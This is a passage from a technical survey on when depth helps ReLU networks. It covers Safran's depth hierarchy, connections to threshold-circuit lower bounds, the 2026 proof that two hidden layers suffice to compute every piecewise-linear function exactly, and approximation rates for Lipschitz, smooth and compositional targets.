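Let h₁ be the function with the 2ᵈ copies of the tent, and consider a shallow network of width w. Its neurons define at most w hyperplanes, and each hyperplane crosses at most d copies, so at least 2ᵈ − wd copies have no hyperplane running through them. The network is affine on each of these copies, so its average squared error on each is at least 1/12.

To construct a target that is hard for two hidden layers, Safran applies the same copying step to h₁, which gives a function h₂ with 2ᵈ tiny copies of h₁. Suppose a network with two hidden layers approximates h₂. On every copy that its first-layer hyperplanes miss, the first hidden layer computes an affine function, so we can merge it into the second. This leaves a network with one hidden layer and the same width to approximate a full copy of h₁, and we already know that its error there is large. Each further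 copying step adds one hidden layer to the network that computes the target and lets us remove one more layer from an approximating network by the same argument.

After H copying steps, the average squared error of a network with H hidden layers of width w is at least

(1/12)(1 − wd/2ᵈ)ᴴ,

provided wd is at most 2ᵈ. The factor in brackets is the smallest share of copies that the hyperplanes miss at each step. For w = 2ᵈ/(2dH), the whole expression is at least 1/24, which is half the error of the constant 1/2. With d = 40, H = 2 and a billion neurons in each layer, the bound is 0.077, against 0.083 for the constant. Two billion neurons would thus reduce the constant's error by no more than about 7%.

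The folding construction of Montúfar and colleagues also makes exponentially many copies with few neurons. But its copies form a regular grid, so one hyperplane can pass through a whole row or slice of them. The lower bound for networks only one layer shallower depends on the shifts as well as the large number of copies.

### The cost in distance or steepness

The cubes in this construction are extremely small. There are about 2^(d(d+1)) ways to choose d + 1 corners, and one set of coefficients has to work for all of them. Safran finds such a set on a grid with spacing of roughly 2^(−d²). The volume of a simplex involves products of d coordinates, so its lower bound is of order 2^(−d³), up to a constant in the exponent, and r must be at least that small. With the smallest constants the proof allows, r is about 2^(−68,600) for d = 40.

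A tent squeezed into such a cube is extremely steep. To bring the target's Lipschitz constant down to 1, Safran stretches the input space by a factor of (4/r)ᴴ. For d = 40 and H = 2, this gives 2⁸⁰ cubes of side 32, around 2^(137,000) from the origin. The largest 64-bit floating-point number is about 2^(1,024). Shrinking the inputs back to an ordinary region would make the target's slopes as large as those distances. The theorem therefore assumes exact real arithmetic, as Telgarsky's does for very deep sawtooths, and no computer could run the three-layer network for 40 inputs in a standard number format.

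A more efficient arrangement of cubes could make these numbers much smaller, but any argument that counts missed copies needs cubes that are exponentially small in d. About 1/r parallel hyperplanes, spaced 2r apart, touch every cube of half-width r. If each hyperplane touches at most d cubes, 1/r must be at least about 2ᵈ/d. For d = 40, the half-width must still be less than 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

The evidence for a second hidden layer is much stronger than the evidence for a third or fourth. With Gaussian inputs, a second layer gives an exponential saving on a target whose typical slope is a few thousand at d = 100. From the third layer on, every known example with a fixed number of layers and constant error has an exponential scale somewhere. It is not known whether this reflects a real limit on what extra layers can do or only a limit of the proof.

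For H = 1, Safran's result still answers the older question of whether a depth separation can hold on bounded inputs without restricting the shallow network's weights. Eldan and Shamir allowed any weights but needed unbounded inputs, while Daniely used bounded inputs but restricted the weights. The inputs in Safran's construction all lie in a bounded region, though it may be far from the origin.

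### Threshold circuits

A proof for well-behaved targets and larger H would also solve long-standing problems about threshold circuits, which are networks of threshold gates. A threshold gate is essentially a neuron whose inputs are 0 or 1 and whose activation function is a step from 0 to 1. A circuit's depth is its number of layers of gates, counting the output gate as a layer.

For circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates, the effect of depth is well understood. Krishnan and Mossel recall that Sipser defined a function for each number of layers, and that Håstad proved in 1986 that circuits with one layer fewer need more than polynomial size to compute it. For threshold circuits, Hajnal and colleagues proved in 1993 that three layers can be exponentially better than two, but their proof requires the weights in the two-layer circuit to be polynomially bounded. It is not known whether the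 result holds without that condition, or whether any larger fixed number of layers can be exponentially better than three.

The best known lower bounds are far from exponential. For a decade, the best lower bound for two-layer circuits with arbitrary weights stayed below n² gates, where n is the number of inputs. In March, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) proved a bound above n² in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*. Nag (2026) proved a lower bound of nearly n³ on the number of connections in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM∘THR and THR∘THR*. For three layers with polynomially bounded weights, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) cites a lower bound of about n^1.5 gates.

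The class NEXP contains every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, including some that seem hopelessly hard. Yet nobody has proved that even one of them cannot be solved by threshold circuits of polynomial size with a fixed number of layers (Computational Complexity blog, 2025). Chen and colleagues still listed this as a big open problem in April 2026.

### Why better-behaved examples are hard to find

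Vardi and Shamir connected these problems to ReLU networks in 2020. If nearly all inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, the target is not too steep, and the distribution is not too concentrated, then rounding each input to a fine grid changes little. Such a grid has only polynomially many values per coordinate.

On such a grid, ReLU networks and threshold circuits can imitate each other. A threshold circuit of polynomial size and a fixed number of layers can add up weighted inputs and apply ReLU, so it can reproduce a ReLU network of fixed depth. In the other direction, one hidden layer can turn each rounded input into binary digits, using roughly one neuron per grid value. Further hidden layers can then act as layers of threshold gates. If a gate compares a whole number z with 0, the two neurons in

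ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z)

do its job, because this expression equals 1 for z ≥ 0 and 0 for z ≤ −1. The output layer converts the resulting digits back into a number. A ReLU network with H hidden layers can therefore imitate a threshold circuit with H − 1 layers of gates.

If polynomial-size threshold circuits with H − 1 layers could compute everything that deeper polynomial-size circuits can, then ReLU networks with H hidden layers could match deeper ReLU networks on these targets. A proof that these ReLU networks cannot match deeper ones would therefore show that deeper threshold circuits are more powerful than those with H − 1 layers. The table gives the consequences for each H, following Safran's account.

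| Hidden layers in the shallower network | What an exponential separation for well-behaved targets would mean for threshold circuits |
|---|---|
| 1 | nothing new |
| 2 | no major new result, as far as is known |
| 3 | more layers beat two layers of gates with any weights, an open problem |
| 4 | more layers beat three layers of gates, an open problem |
| 5 or more | more layers beat four or more layers of gates, an open problem for which most known methods cannot work |

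Safran's hierarchy has no such consequences because all its inputs lie at exponential distances. Extracting the digits of the grid values with a single hidden layer would take exponentially many neurons, one for each value, so the imitation fails at its first step.

The last row's warning about methods comes from a 1997 result of Razborov and Rudich. Most proofs that small circuits cannot compute some function identify a property that no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich call such a proof "natural" if the property also holds for a good share of all functions and a computer can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's full table of values.

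Such a test would also break some cryptography. Pseudorandom functions have small circuits but are designed so that no efficient test can distinguish them from truly random ones. This test would distinguish them, because many random functions have the property and no pseudorandom function does. Polynomial-size threshold circuits with four layers can compute functions that researchers believe are pseudorandom. If they are right, no natural proof can establish the lower bounds in the last row. Those bounds could still be true, but proving them would require an unfamiliar kind of argument.

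### Binary inputs and exact outputs

Krishnan and Mossel's product of square roots of primes shows how exact real numbers get around the barrier. Their network keeps a running product a and uses two neurons per layer to decide whether to multiply it by √p:

ReLU(a − Mx) + ReLU(√p · a − M(1 − x)).

Here x is the binary input for the prime p, and M is a number larger than any value the product can take. If x = 0, the first neuron returns a and the second returns zero. If x = 1, the first returns zero and the second returns √p · a. Repeating this step for each prime gives the whole product.

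Their exponential lower bound on the width holds for every fixed number of layers, but the compact network has about n layers, so this is the same kind of result as Telgarsky's. Safran notes that it does not separate any two fixed depths and that it gives only a constant lower bound on the width of networks one layer shallower than the compact one.

Krishnan and Mossel also show why they need a real-valued output. Suppose ReLU networks of polynomial width could not compute some explicit yes-or-no function of n binary inputs, even if the number of layers grows slowly with n and the weights have polynomially many digits. Then no threshold circuit of polynomial size and fixed depth could compute it either, because replacing each threshold gate by the two neurons above would turn the circuit into such a ReLU network. Nobody has managed to prove a lower bound of this kind for threshold circuits.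 Counting the independent outputs of a network avoids this difficulty because it relies on infinitely many digits, and a yes-or-no function has only two outputs to count.

### Circuit results since October 2026

AI systems have proved several major results about circuits since October 2026, but none of those described here removes the obstacle. As of 7 October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a new bound for circuits with three layers, but no heading mentions a depth separation for threshold circuits.

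In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof gives a lower bound for computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant in which every term has a plus sign. The theorem covers circuits that add and multiply but have no threshold gates. Such a circuit needs size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0, to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. This bound grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential in n.

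The same month, OpenAI proved a lower bound on the size of general Boolean circuits that decide whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) gives the bound as n times a power of log n. This is a first for general circuits, but the bound is far too small to separate polynomial from exponential size.

Separating networks with three hidden layers from those with two has no known consequence for open problems about circuits, so it does not have to wait for progress on them. Safran proposes it as the next step. An example with inputs at a polynomial distance and a moderately steep target function would be the first exponential gap of this kind beyond the second hidden layer.

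## Is there any function that only a deep network can compute?

The savings described so far concern the number of neurons. A separate question is whether any function needs many hidden layers, however wide each layer may be. By the universal approximation theorem, none does if the network only has to approximate the function on a bounded region. For exact representation, the question concerns only piecewise-linear functions, since ReLU networks compute no others, and it stayed open until October 2026. Some of these functions need two hidden layers, but none needs more.

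### Why the maximum decides the question

Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every piecewise-linear function of n inputs is a signed sum of maxima, in which each term is plus or minus the maximum of n + 1 affine functions. With one input, the hat function on the interval from 0 to 1 is a single such term, −max(−2x, 2x − 2). With two inputs, maxima of three functions are enough to build a maximum of four:

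max(0, x, y, x + y) = max(0, x, y) + max(x, y, x + y) − max(x, y).

At x = y = 1, for example, the right side is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2.

A network can compute all the terms side by side and add them in its output layer. So if some number of hidden layers is enough to compute the maximum of n + 1 numbers, it is also enough to compute every piecewise-linear function of n inputs. The maximum is itself piecewise linear, so if computing it required many layers, it would be a function that only a deep network can compute.

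The obvious way to compute a maximum is a knockout tournament. Three neurons can compute the larger of two numbers, so for eight numbers a first hidden layer of 12 neurons produces four winners, a second layer of six produces two, and a third layer of three produces the maximum. For n numbers, the tournament takes log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. Arora and colleagues combined this method with Wang and Sun's theorem to show that log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, are enough to compute every piecewise-linear function of n inputs.

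### One hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers

Fixing one of the three numbers at 0 leaves the function max(0, x, y) of two inputs. Its graph has three flat pieces that meet in creases along three half-lines from the origin: x = 0 with y negative, y = 0 with x negative, and x = y with both positive.

In the output of a shallow ReLU network, a crease (a line where the gradient jumps) cannot stop partway. Crossing the line w·x + b = 0 changes the gradient of the term a·ReLU(w·x + b) by aw, which is the same at every point of the line. If several neurons share the line, their total change is also the same everywhere on it. The output therefore has a crease along the whole line or no crease there at all, apart from points where other lines cross it. But max(0, x, y) has a crease on only half of the line x = 0, so no shallow network can compute it, even on an arbitrarily small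 disc around the origin.

Mukherjee and Basu published the first proof in 2017. In *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, Safran (2026) points out that their proof omits the case where neurons share a line and cancel each other's creases, and gives a complete proof. Two hidden layers remove the difficulty because a second-layer neuron's boundary can bend wherever a first-layer neuron switches on or off.

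### The conjecture that depth must grow

In 2021 Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that the tournament uses as few layers as possible. The smallest open case was five numbers, for which the tournament uses three hidden layers.

Several partial results supported the conjecture. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved it in 2023 for networks whose weights are all integers. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert then showed that with fractional weights, computing the maximum of n numbers takes at least log_p n hidden layers if the prime p divides none of the weights' denominators. The denominators of decimal fractions have only 2 and 5 as prime factors, so for such weights p = 3 gives a lower bound of log₃ n.

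The conjecture itself turned out to be false. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, found a formula that computes the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers:

max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½ (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄),

P₁ = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄)),

Q = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄),

Rᵢⱼ = max(2x₅, xᵢ + xⱼ, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄).

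P₂ is P₁ with the indices 1 and 2 swapped. P₃ and P₄ come from P₁ and P₂ by swapping the pair 1, 2 with the pair 3, 4. A first hidden layer can compute the maximum of two quantities, such as max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂) or max(x₁, x₃). Each of the nine terms is then the maximum of two sums of first-layer results, so computing it takes a second layer.

If x₅ is the largest input, all nine terms equal 2x₅, so the total is ½ · 2x₅ = x₅. If x₁ is the largest, P₁ equals 2x₁ and the other terms cancel, because P₂ = R₂₃, P₃ = R₁₃, P₄ = R₁₄ and Q = R₂₄. For the inputs 5, 1, 2, 3 and 0, the positive terms are 10, 6, 7, 8 and 6 and the negative ones are 7, 8, 6 and 6, which gives ½(37 − 27) = 5. The remaining cases follow by symmetry. The theorem about integer weights does not apply to this formula because of the factor ½.

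Bakaev and colleagues then used the same identity repeatedly, so that each further hidden layer roughly triples how many numbers a network can handle. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* replaced the hand-made formula with a computer search. The search considers terms of the form

max(sum of k pairwise maxima, another sum of k pairwise maxima),

each of which takes two hidden layers, and looks for a combination that equals the maximum. Because the maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, each candidate can be averaged over all orderings and then checked only on inputs sorted by size. There every pairwise maximum is simply one of the inputs. What remains is a finite system of linear equations, which a computer can solve in exact fractions.

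| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Computer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 numbers | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found different formulas for the maximum of five to eight numbers. Their system for eight numbers has 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns, and the systems for nine and ten were too large for them to solve exactly. Such a search could never settle the question for every n, but its success suggested that two hidden layers are always enough, contrary to the original conjecture.

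### Two hidden layers are always enough

*Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proved that ReLU networks with two hidden layers can compute every piecewise-linear function exactly. If the function has rational coefficients, the network can have rational weights.

The proof translates functions into shapes. For a polytope P, a solid with flat faces in any number of dimensions, let

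h_P(x) = the largest value of p·x over all points p in P.

The largest value always occurs at a corner, so h_P is a maximum of finitely many linear functions, one per corner. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex with n corners and n − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle for n = 3 and a tetrahedron for n = 4.

Operations on functions become operations on shapes. Adding two functions corresponds to adding their polytopes, which means forming all sums of a point of one and a point of the other. Taking the maximum of two functions corresponds to joining their polytopes into the smallest convex shape that contains both. A neuron ReLU(w·x) in the first hidden layer corresponds to the line segment from 0 to w, and sums of segments are parallelograms, boxes and similar shapes. A second hidden layer can join two such shapes. The simplest new shape it produces is a pyramid, which joins a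 single point to a slanted box (a parallelepiped). Its function is

max(c·x, max(a₁·x, b₁·x) + max(a₂·x, b₂·x) + …),

where c is the tip of the pyramid and the segments from aᵢ to bᵢ add up to its base.

Cutting a polytope into pieces costs no depth. If a flat cut divides P into P₁ and P₂, then

h_P = h_{P₁} + h_{P₂} − h_{cut},

where the last term belongs to the face along which the two pieces meet. The formula for max(0, x, y, x + y) above is an example. It cuts a square along its diagonal into two triangles.

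The maximum of four numbers shows how cutting helps. The sum of a triangle and a segment is a prism, and one cut divides a prism into a tetrahedron and a pyramid with a four-sided base. With one of the four numbers fixed at 0, the cutting rule gives

max(0, x, y, z) = max(0, x, y) + max(0, z) + max(x, y, z) − max(z, max(x, y) + max(0, z)).

The last term is the pyramid. All the others are maxima of at most three numbers, whose shapes have fewer dimensions than the tetrahedron.

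The general proof is by induction. Suppose that two hidden layers are enough for the maximum of n − 1 numbers. Then they are enough for every shape with at most n − 2 dimensions, because Wang and Sun's theorem breaks the shape's function into such maxima. The remaining step is to write the simplex for n numbers as a signed sum of pyramids. The sum can be off by lower-dimensional shapes, since two hidden layers are already enough for those.

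Brunck and colleagues do this in two ways. In their direct construction, they enlarge the simplex by a factor of n, move its centre to the origin and cut it wherever a coordinate changes sign. For n = 3, this divides the enlarged triangle into three copies of the original and three parallelograms, which are sums of segments. For every n, the pieces with exactly one negative coordinate are copies of the original simplex, and the other pieces are sums of lower-dimensional simplices.

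The construction then covers the enlarged simplex with n!·2ⁿ⁻² overlapping pyramids, some counted positively and some negatively. The net count at a given point can be found by treating its coordinates as the steps of a walk towards a target level. All walks cancel except those that step up whenever they are below the target and down whenever they are above it. The number of these walks depends only on how many coordinates are positive, so the net count is constant on each piece. Each of the n copies of the simplex has a net count of (n − 1)!, up to a common sign, so dividing by n! leaves one simplex, plus lower-dimensional shapes that the induction already covers.

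The other proof works with boundaries, since the faces of a polytope determine its function apart from lower-dimensional terms. The faces of a simplex are smaller simplices, which the induction has already built from pyramids. The proof then uses homological algebra to show that these pyramids together form the boundary of a combination of larger pyramids.

Brunck and colleagues list two concurrent proofs, one by Zimmermann and one by Tallavarjula and Rastegar. In *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, Zimmermann (2026) describes his network as a simplification of theirs. There is little reason to doubt the result, because Zimmermann and Brunck's group both provide versions in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

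AI models contributed to both the mathematics and the checking. According to Brunck and colleagues, they devised the strategy of the boundary proof themselves, while ChatGPT models proved one of its main lemmas and supplied a doubling trick that another depends on. For the direct proof, the researchers proposed cutting the simplex into pyramids and handling the remainders by induction. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out small cases, found patterns in them and proposed the concrete constructions behind the two central lemmas. It also wrote the Lean version from a draft with minimal human help, and the researchers checked that the Lean definitions and statements matched theirs. Zimmermann found his results through a proof search in Lean with Claude Code and Codex.

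### What two hidden layers cost

Zimmermann's network for the maximum of N numbers has N(N − 1)/2 + N + 1 neurons in its first hidden layer, which is of order N². The size of the second layer grows like 2 to the power of a constant times N log N. The table compares values from his exact formula with the tournament, which uses two neurons to carry forward a number without a partner.

| Numbers | Zimmermann, first layer | Zimmermann, second layer | Tournament |
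|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 neurons in 2 layers |
| 4 | 11 | 314 | 9 neurons in 2 layers |
| 5 | 16 | 9,702 | 16 neurons in 3 layers |
| 8 | 37 | 496,868,850 | 21 neurons in 3 layers |

For eight numbers, removing one hidden layer from the tournament increases the number of neurons from 21 to half a billion. In some cases, much smaller networks with two hidden layers exist. Bakaev and colleagues' formula for five numbers needs at most 27 neurons in the second layer, three for each of its nine terms. For a general piecewise-linear function, the number of neurons needed for one maximum is multiplied by the number of terms in Wang and Sun's sum, and the number of terms can be very large.

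The weights also need high precision. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert proved that a network with two hidden layers and rational weights can compute the maximum of n numbers only if every prime p with p² < n divides the denominator of some weight. For n = 1,000 these are the primes up to 31, whose product is about 2 × 10¹¹. The number of binary digits required grows roughly as √n. Brunck and colleagues divide by n!, which is divisible by all these primes, and show that a number of digits polynomial in n is enough.

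For ten or more numbers, one of the required primes is 3. Binary floating-point numbers cannot represent a fraction such as 1/3 exactly, so a network with two hidden layers and weights stored in that format cannot compute the maximum of ten numbers exactly, even if its arithmetic is exact. The tournament needs only the weights −1, 0 and 1.

The original conjecture therefore still stands for integer weights. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, notes that none of the three known constructions with two hidden layers is known to have a description of length polynomial in n, counting every digit of every weight. He gives networks with rational weights that have descriptions of polynomial length and use on the order of log n / log log n hidden layers. That is slightly fewer layers than the tournament needs, but the number still grows with n.

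### How many neurons the maximum needs

None of this proves that a network with two hidden layers needs so many neurons. The known lower bounds for computing the maximum are far below the sizes of the known constructions. Safran proves that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of at least about d²/8 to compute the maximum of d numbers exactly, whatever its weights. For d = 100, his bound is 1,224 neurons.

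Safran's proof finds three inputs that the first hidden layer effectively ignores. He first removes the biases, which at most doubles the width, and ensures that every first-layer neuron gives nonzero weight to at least two inputs. He then lists all pairs of the d inputs and, for each first-layer neuron, crosses out one pair to which it gives nonzero weights. By Mantel's theorem, any list of more than d²/4 pairs contains all three pairs among some three inputs. So if the layer has too few neurons to reduce the list to d²/4 pairs, three such inputs remain.

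Every first-layer neuron then has a nonzero weight on at least one input outside this group of three. Suitable, very negative values for the outside inputs keep each neuron either on or off while the three chosen inputs vary between 0 and 1. The first hidden layer is then affine in these three inputs, so it can be merged into the second. This would leave a network with one hidden layer that computes the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible.

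For more hidden layers, Safran uses Turán's theorem to find larger groups of inputs and removes one layer at a time. With H hidden layers the width must be at least

0.1 · d^(1 + 1/(2^(H−1) − 1)),

provided H + 1 is at most log₂ log₂ d. The exponent is 2 for two hidden layers, 4/3 for three and 8/7 for four, so the requirement falls quickly towards a linear one. Exactness matters here, since Dutta, Safran and Valiant (2026), in *The Median is Easier than it Looks*, approximate the maximum extremely closely, on average over the unit cube, with linear width and a fixed number of layers.

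With two hidden layers, the minimum size of the first is almost settled. Zimmermann cites Lu's lower bound of N(N − 1)/2 − ⌊4N/3⌋ neurons, which is 4,817 for N = 100, and his own network uses 5,051. He knows of no lower bound for the second layer that grows with N. Whether computing the maximum requires exponentially many neurons there is an open problem, and the half a billion in the table may only reflect how the construction works.

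### A function for which the third layer is exponentially cheaper

In *Every Layer Counts*, besides his hierarchy for average error, Safran constructs a function of d inputs that provably takes exponentially more neurons to compute exactly with two hidden layers than with three. A network with three hidden layers can compute it with width of order d⁴. Any network with two that matches the function everywhere on the cube [−1, 1]^d needs at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons in its first layer, or almost 14 billion for d = 40.

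The construction starts from

t(x) = max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|),

which takes two hidden layers, one with 2d neurons for the absolute values and one with a single neuron. Consider the 2^(d−1) points whose last coordinate is 0 and whose other coordinates are each 1/(d − 1) or −1/(d − 1). Near such a point, t has the form max(0, u − |v|), where u and v are affine functions that equal 0 at the point. This function has a crease that stops there, so no network with one hidden layer can match t on any neighbourhood of the point, however small.

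A network with two hidden layers that matches t must therefore have the boundary of some first-layer neuron passing through every one of these points. Otherwise, its first layer would be affine near one of them and could be merged into the second. For t itself, a single neuron is enough, because all the points lie on the flat boundary x_d = 0. Safran shifts the points slightly, as in his hierarchy, so that no flat boundary contains more than d of them. The deeper network can undo the shifts with one extra hidden layer of width order d⁴, while a network with two hidden layers now needs at least 2^(d−1)/d boundaries.

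Unlike the hierarchy, this example involves no exponential distances or slopes. The target takes values between 0 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2√d. But a learner that tolerates a small error would not need the third layer. The shifts are small, so t is uniformly close to the shifted target, and a network with only two hidden layers and 2d + 1 neurons can compute t.

The theorem of Brunck and colleagues implies that some network with two hidden layers computes even the shifted target exactly, though the resources it needs are exponential. Depth beyond two hidden layers therefore lets ReLU networks compute functions exactly with fewer neurons and less precise weights, but it doesn't add any functions they can compute.

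## Which functions gain from depth, and which do not?

Every exponential saving so far is for a target function built to show it, so these results do not show how often depth helps. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) recall in *Why and When Can Deep* that Bengio and LeCun once claimed that most functions with a compact deep network have no compact shallow one. Even if that is true, functions with a compact deep network are a vanishingly small share of all functions.

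### Functions without structure

There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 2ⁿ possible lists of n binary inputs. An architecture whose weights take up B bits in total has at most 2^B settings, so it can compute at most 2^B of these functions, however many layers it has. If B = 2ⁿ − 20, that is fewer than one in a million. For n = 100 and 32-bit weights, this value of B corresponds to about 4 × 10²⁸ weights.

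This count does not cover weights with unlimited digits, but a similar one does. The VC dimension of an architecture is the largest number of inputs on which it can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers, counting outputs above some threshold as "yes". For a ReLU network with W weights and L hidden layers, it is at most C·W·L·ln W, where C is a constant. In *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, Yarotsky (2018) takes this bound from Bartlett and colleagues.

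To compute even half of all Boolean functions of n inputs, an architecture needs a VC dimension of about 2ⁿ/2. Since a network has no more layers than weights, the number of weights W must be at least of order 2^(n/2)/√n. So extreme depth can at best reduce the number of weights to roughly its square root, which is still exponential in n.

### Lipschitz targets

The same square root appears for continuous targets. Yarotsky proves that ReLU networks with W weights and a fixed number of layers can approximate any function of d inputs on the unit cube with Lipschitz constant 1 to a uniform error of order W^(−1/d). Very deep networks can reach W^(−2/d), which is the best possible exponent for ReLU networks. The number of weights needed for error ε therefore falls from order ε^(−d) to order ε^(−d/2). With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁵ weights instead of 10¹⁰, ignoring constants.

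The limit follows from the VC dimension. To approximate every target made of upward and downward pyramids, an architecture must produce every pattern of directions on about ε^(−d) grid cells. Its VC dimension, which is at most of order W·L·ln W, must therefore be at least of order ε^(−d). So W can be close to ε^(−d/2) only if L grows almost in proportion to W. Yarotsky's networks with the fastest approximation rate have constant width 2d + 10. For d = 10, each layer has 930 weights, so 10⁵ weights would form just over a hundred layers.

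#### Storing a table in the digits of a weight

These networks use fewer weights by packing many numbers into each weight. They first approximate the target on a coarse grid with about W cells, then correct the result on a much finer grid inside each cell. Rounded to multiples of a small unit, the corrections at neighbouring fine grid points differ by −1, 0 or 1 units. The network stores all of a cell's differences as the base-3 digits of a single weight, and a long chain of layers extracts them one at a time.

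A simpler code, described in Nagler (2026), *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, shows how neurons can read digits. Write a string of zeros and ones b₁, b₂, b₃, … as

θ = b₁/3 + b₂/9 + b₃/27 + ….

Because the digit 2 never occurs, θ is at most 1/6 when b₁ = 0 and at least 1/3 when b₁ = 1. Two neurons can therefore recover the first digit exactly:

b₁ = ReLU(6θ − 1) − ReLU(6θ − 2).

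The number 3θ − b₁ then encodes the remaining digits. For the string 1, 0, 1, θ is 10/27. The formula gives the first digit as 1.22 − 0.22 = 1, so 3θ − b₁ is 1/9. The second step gives the digit 0 and leaves 1/3, and the third gives the digit 1.

In the example with ten inputs, each of the 10⁵ weights must store on the order of 10⁵ digits, so the network holds about 10¹⁰ digits in total. A table with the same error has about that many entries. A 32-bit number, however, can hold only about 20 base-3 digits. If the weights have fixed precision, the bit-counting argument applies again, and depth does not improve the exponent.

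The choice of weights is also unstable. A tiny change in the target can push one correction past a rounding boundary and change a digit of a weight. If it is the first digit, the weight jumps by 1/3. Yarotsky uses a 1989 theorem of DeVore and colleagues to show that some such instability is unavoidable, because if the weights vary continuously with the target, the exponent cannot be better than the 1/d of networks with a fixed number of layers.

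#### Smoother targets

Nagler extends the picture to targets with any degree of smoothness s. ReLU networks with width of order N, depth of order L and weights no larger than 1 can reach an error of order

(N²L² log N)^(−s/d),

and no networks of that size with bounded weights can do better. Such a network has about N²L weights, so very deep, narrow networks again need roughly the square root of the number that networks of fixed depth need. Unlike Yarotsky's proof, in which the error bound has a factor of about 3.5 × 10⁸ for d = 10, Nagler's has constants that grow only polynomially with d.

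The network achieves this rate by storing differences of differences. For example, x² has the values 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16 at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The gaps between these values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, which grow by 0.02 each time. In units of 0.01, the network only has to store the digit 2 for each further grid point. Smoothness makes the table more compressible, but its size is still exponential in d.

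### Targets built from small parts

Depth helps much more when a target is a composition of functions that each have few inputs. Mhaskar and Poggio (2016), in *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*, use the example

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈))).

The seven functions h form a tree, and each combines two numbers into one. A tree of this kind with d inputs has d − 1 functions.

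Suppose every h has s bounded derivatives. A network with one hidden layer that treats f as an arbitrary function of d variables needs on the order of ε^(−d/s) neurons. A deep network can instead approximate each h separately. Each has only two inputs, so it takes on the order of ε^(−2/s) neurons, and the whole tree takes

(d − 1) ε^(−2/s).

For d = 8, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two counts are 10⁸ and 7 × 100 = 700. The 700 neurons fit in three hidden layers of 400, 200 and 100.

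This formula leaves out how errors build up through the tree. Suppose that changing the two inputs of any h changes its output by no more than the sum of the two changes, and that each small network is within δ of its h. The error is then at most δ after the first level, 2δ + δ = 3δ after the second and 7δ after the third. In a full tree with d inputs, it is at most (d − 1)δ. To guarantee a final error of at most 0.1 with eight inputs, each small network must be accurate to within 1/70, which takes 7 × 70² = 34,300 neurons in total.

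| Inputs | One hidden layer, any Lipschitz target | Tree, simple formula | Tree, allowing for error build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10⁸ | 700 | 34,300 |
| 16 | 10¹⁶ | 1,500 | 337,500 |
| 64 | 10⁶⁴ | 6,300 | about 25 million |

The tree still needs only polynomially many neurons. Setting unwanted weights to zero turns a fully connected network into any such tree, so a suitable network exists even if nobody knows in advance which inputs belong together.

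The parts have to be simple, though. Poggio and colleagues give the general count as a sum of terms ε^(−k/s), one for each part, where k is the part's number of inputs and s is its smoothness. In the example, a single part with six inputs and s = 1 would raise the count to about 10⁶.

Smoothness is just as important. By the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, every continuous function of many variables can be built by adding and composing continuous functions of one variable. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) notes that these one-variable functions do not give optimal or constructive approximations. They can be too rough for the counts above to apply.

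#### Is the comparison fair?

The figure of 10⁸ is for the hardest function among all Lipschitz functions of eight inputs. A particular function with the tree structure may be far easier for a shallow network to approximate. The sum x₁ + … + x₈ has this structure, with every h adding its two inputs, yet two ReLU neurons in one hidden layer compute it exactly. Poggio and colleagues acknowledge that depth has no advantage for addition, and that proving a lower bound requires a specific compositional function that shallow networks cannot approximate efficiently.

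One theorem offered as an example of a gain from depth concerns functions of the form f₂(f₁(x)), but its bounds do not establish a gap between shallow and deep networks. Under the theorem, a network with N neurons in one hidden layer has an error of at least order 2^(−N/(d−1)), while networks with two hidden layers can reach an error of order N^(−4/d). For d = 8 and N = 700, leaving out constants, the lower bound for the shallow network is about 10⁻³⁰ and the upper bound for the deeper one is about 0.04. Both bounds could therefore hold even if the shallow network had the smaller error.

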